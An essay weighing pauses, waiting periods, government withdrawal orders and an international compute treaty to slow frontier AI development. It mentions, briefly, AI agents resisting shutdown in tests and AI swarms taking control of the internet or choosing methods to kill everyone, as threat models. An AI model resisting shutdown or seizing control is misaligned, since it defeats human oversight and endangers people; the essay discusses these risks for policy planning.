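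In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, distinguishes progress in safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to hold back when necessary. A slowdown gives people time to improve safety methods and tests, and without good tests they can't tell when to slow down.

Companies and the public also stand to lose different things by waiting. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the danger worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei proposed slowing down, and a limit on every company can protect whichever one is ahead. This is a good argument for a law, and Amodei himself now asks for one that would let the government block both the release of a model and its use inside a company. After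 June, one might worry about how officials would use that power. Lifland expects the judgments to be disputed whoever makes them, because so little is known about measuring these risks, but still prefers the government to companies judging their own products.

### Should one company stop by itself?

The best argument for a pause by one company is that it can start tomorrow, without a treaty, a law or an agreed definition. The strongest objection is that the less careful companies would carry on.

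Alexander (2026) makes the second argument in *Against SURA* ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"). He would prefer a global pause. If that fails, he wants the careful companies to pause together at the last safe moment, for as long as their joint lead over the nearest careless company allows, and to spend that time on alignment. By then they would have very advanced AI to help with the research, whereas a company that stops early loses its lead while its AI is still too weak to help much. Alexander admits that his plan is dangerous.

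In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) replies that Alexander has attacked the weakest kind of pause. Irving proposes a conditional one, in which a leading company would stop training more capable models and move its researchers to alignment and products, then resume if nobody followed. Alexander would instead have companies promise in advance to pause if others do, but Irving doubts this is any easier to arrange, because each company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what the others were doing.

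Irving's version is much better than a permanent withdrawal, because a company that resumes after a few weeks gives up only part of its lead. The remaining disagreement is about when to use that lead. Alexander's plan requires a company to recognise the last safe moment. Christiano's range for the automation of AI research runs from several months to several years, and the leading companies are only a few months apart, so a small error could use up the whole lead. Irving's plan uses some of the lead to send a signal that competitors may ignore. A short horizon favours Irving's plan, since a company may have no later chance to use its lead.

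Christiano has proposed a different condition for a pause. As Patel summarises it, companies should stop making algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. If China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, the company that built it could no longer slow down safely, even if it saw its models going wrong. Companies can check their progress towards this condition fairly easily, whereas nobody yet knows how to tell whether a superintelligence is aligned.

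### Should everyone stop?

A pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. They want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt that could last for decades.

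The proposed agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so nobody could legally train another model like it. People could keep using existing models that are safe. Inspectors would check how owners used their chips, and owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth) in a monitored building. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, because they make a model more capable for the same amount of computing.

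Scher and colleagues argue that we would never accept a 10% chance of extinction from anything else. The nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that, under their proposal, the world would lose some of AI's benefits, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and some governments might abuse their new powers.

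Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes careful companies can build it safely. But by his own figures, even a slowdown would be hard to sustain for long enough without an international agreement. He wants an extra year or two for alignment, and American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Unless the United States can lengthen its lead, a slowdown at home would end before the work was finished. Lifland thinks alignment will take many years, which makes international cooperation even more important. He would pause at once to show China that the United States was serious, and try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as possible.

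RAND's Michael Vermeer also opposes a shutdown, and his team's findings support a less drastic policy. If an AI needs human help, secrecy and control of physical systems to kill everyone, governments can guard missiles, watch chemical production and track dangerous pathogens without giving up AI. They would benefit from most of these precautions anyway. This is a strong argument against a shutdown for someone who worries mainly about extinction by a weapon, but a much weaker one for someone who worries that AI will first take control and choose its methods later.

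A treaty would take too long to reduce the danger in the coming twelve months. Scher and colleagues say the political will doesn't exist yet. They suggest building the agreement in stages, and the early ones, such as locating the world's AI chips, would be useful even if the rest never followed. A government that expects to want a treaty in 2028 has to start on those early stages now.

### Comparing the measures

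The table compares these measures on the points that matter most when time is short. The entries are rough judgments, except for the dates of the June order.

| Measure | Time to take effect | How easily reversed | Cost if the alarm is false | Dependence on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis plans and emergency powers | Months | Easily | Low | Low |
| Independent evaluators inside companies | Weeks to months | Easily | Low | Low |
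| Defences against cyberattacks and disease | Weeks to years | Seldom necessary | Low, because they help anyway | Low |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Weeks if voluntary, longer by law | Easily | Moderate | Moderate |
| Conditional pause by one company | Days | Fairly easily for a few months | Part of the company's lead | High |
| Government order to withdraw a model | Hours | 18 days in June 2026 | High for users and the company | Moderate |
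| International halt | Probably years | Slowly | Very high | Very high |

Crisis plans, evaluators and defences are worth starting at once under almost any estimate of the risk, because they cost little and don't require anyone else to cooperate. A waiting period is worth adding if the risk is near Christiano's 4%, since it slows the step that makes a one-year catastrophe possible. The case for an immediate pause depends much more on the probability and on what people would achieve in the extra time, as the break-even calculations showed. Even officials who reject a pause today should prepare the legal power to impose one and decide what would make them use it. Otherwise they may have to rely on an export order again.

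### False alarms and the end of the year

Warnings that come to nothing can make people ignore later ones. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) says that some of the people who warned most loudly about AI in 2023 and 2024 sounded like a religious movement and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it, which he thinks made a backlash inevitable. He has an interest in saying this, since some of those people wanted to stop companies like his. But false alarms are a familiar cause of backlash, and the backlash would be worse after a year in which a government had closed down an industry over a danger that never appeared.

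Even a justified warning about an unlikely catastrophe will usually be followed by no catastrophe. A forecaster who correctly puts the risk at 4% every year has a better than even chance of seeing sixteen years in a row without one, which would look to the public like sixteen false alarms. Officials can limit the loss of trust by giving the probability with each warning and choosing measures that people are unlikely to resent if nothing happens, such as repairing hospital software.

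It is also hard to tell afterwards whether a precaution worked or was unnecessary. Programmers spent years correcting software that could not handle the year 2000. Very little went wrong when the date arrived, and people still argue about whether so much work was needed.

Christiano's twelve months end in September 2027, and by his own estimate, by far the most likely outcome is that people will still be in control. A government that acts this winter should publish in advance what it will do then. It should explain that every serious estimate put a year without a catastrophe as likely, so such a year is very weak evidence against the warning. Burdensome measures such as waiting periods should end on a fixed date unless independent evaluators report a specific finding, such as that AI now does nearly all the research at a leading company or that agents resisted being shut down in tests. The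 government should keep crisis plans and basic defences in place and review them every year.

The government should also list the findings that would lead it to ease the restrictions. Amodei's warning in September suggests one. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the whole internet. Evaluators can test for the abilities this would require without waiting for an attack. If the best agents are still far from having them in September 2027, that will be a much better reason to ease the restrictions than the absence of an attack.
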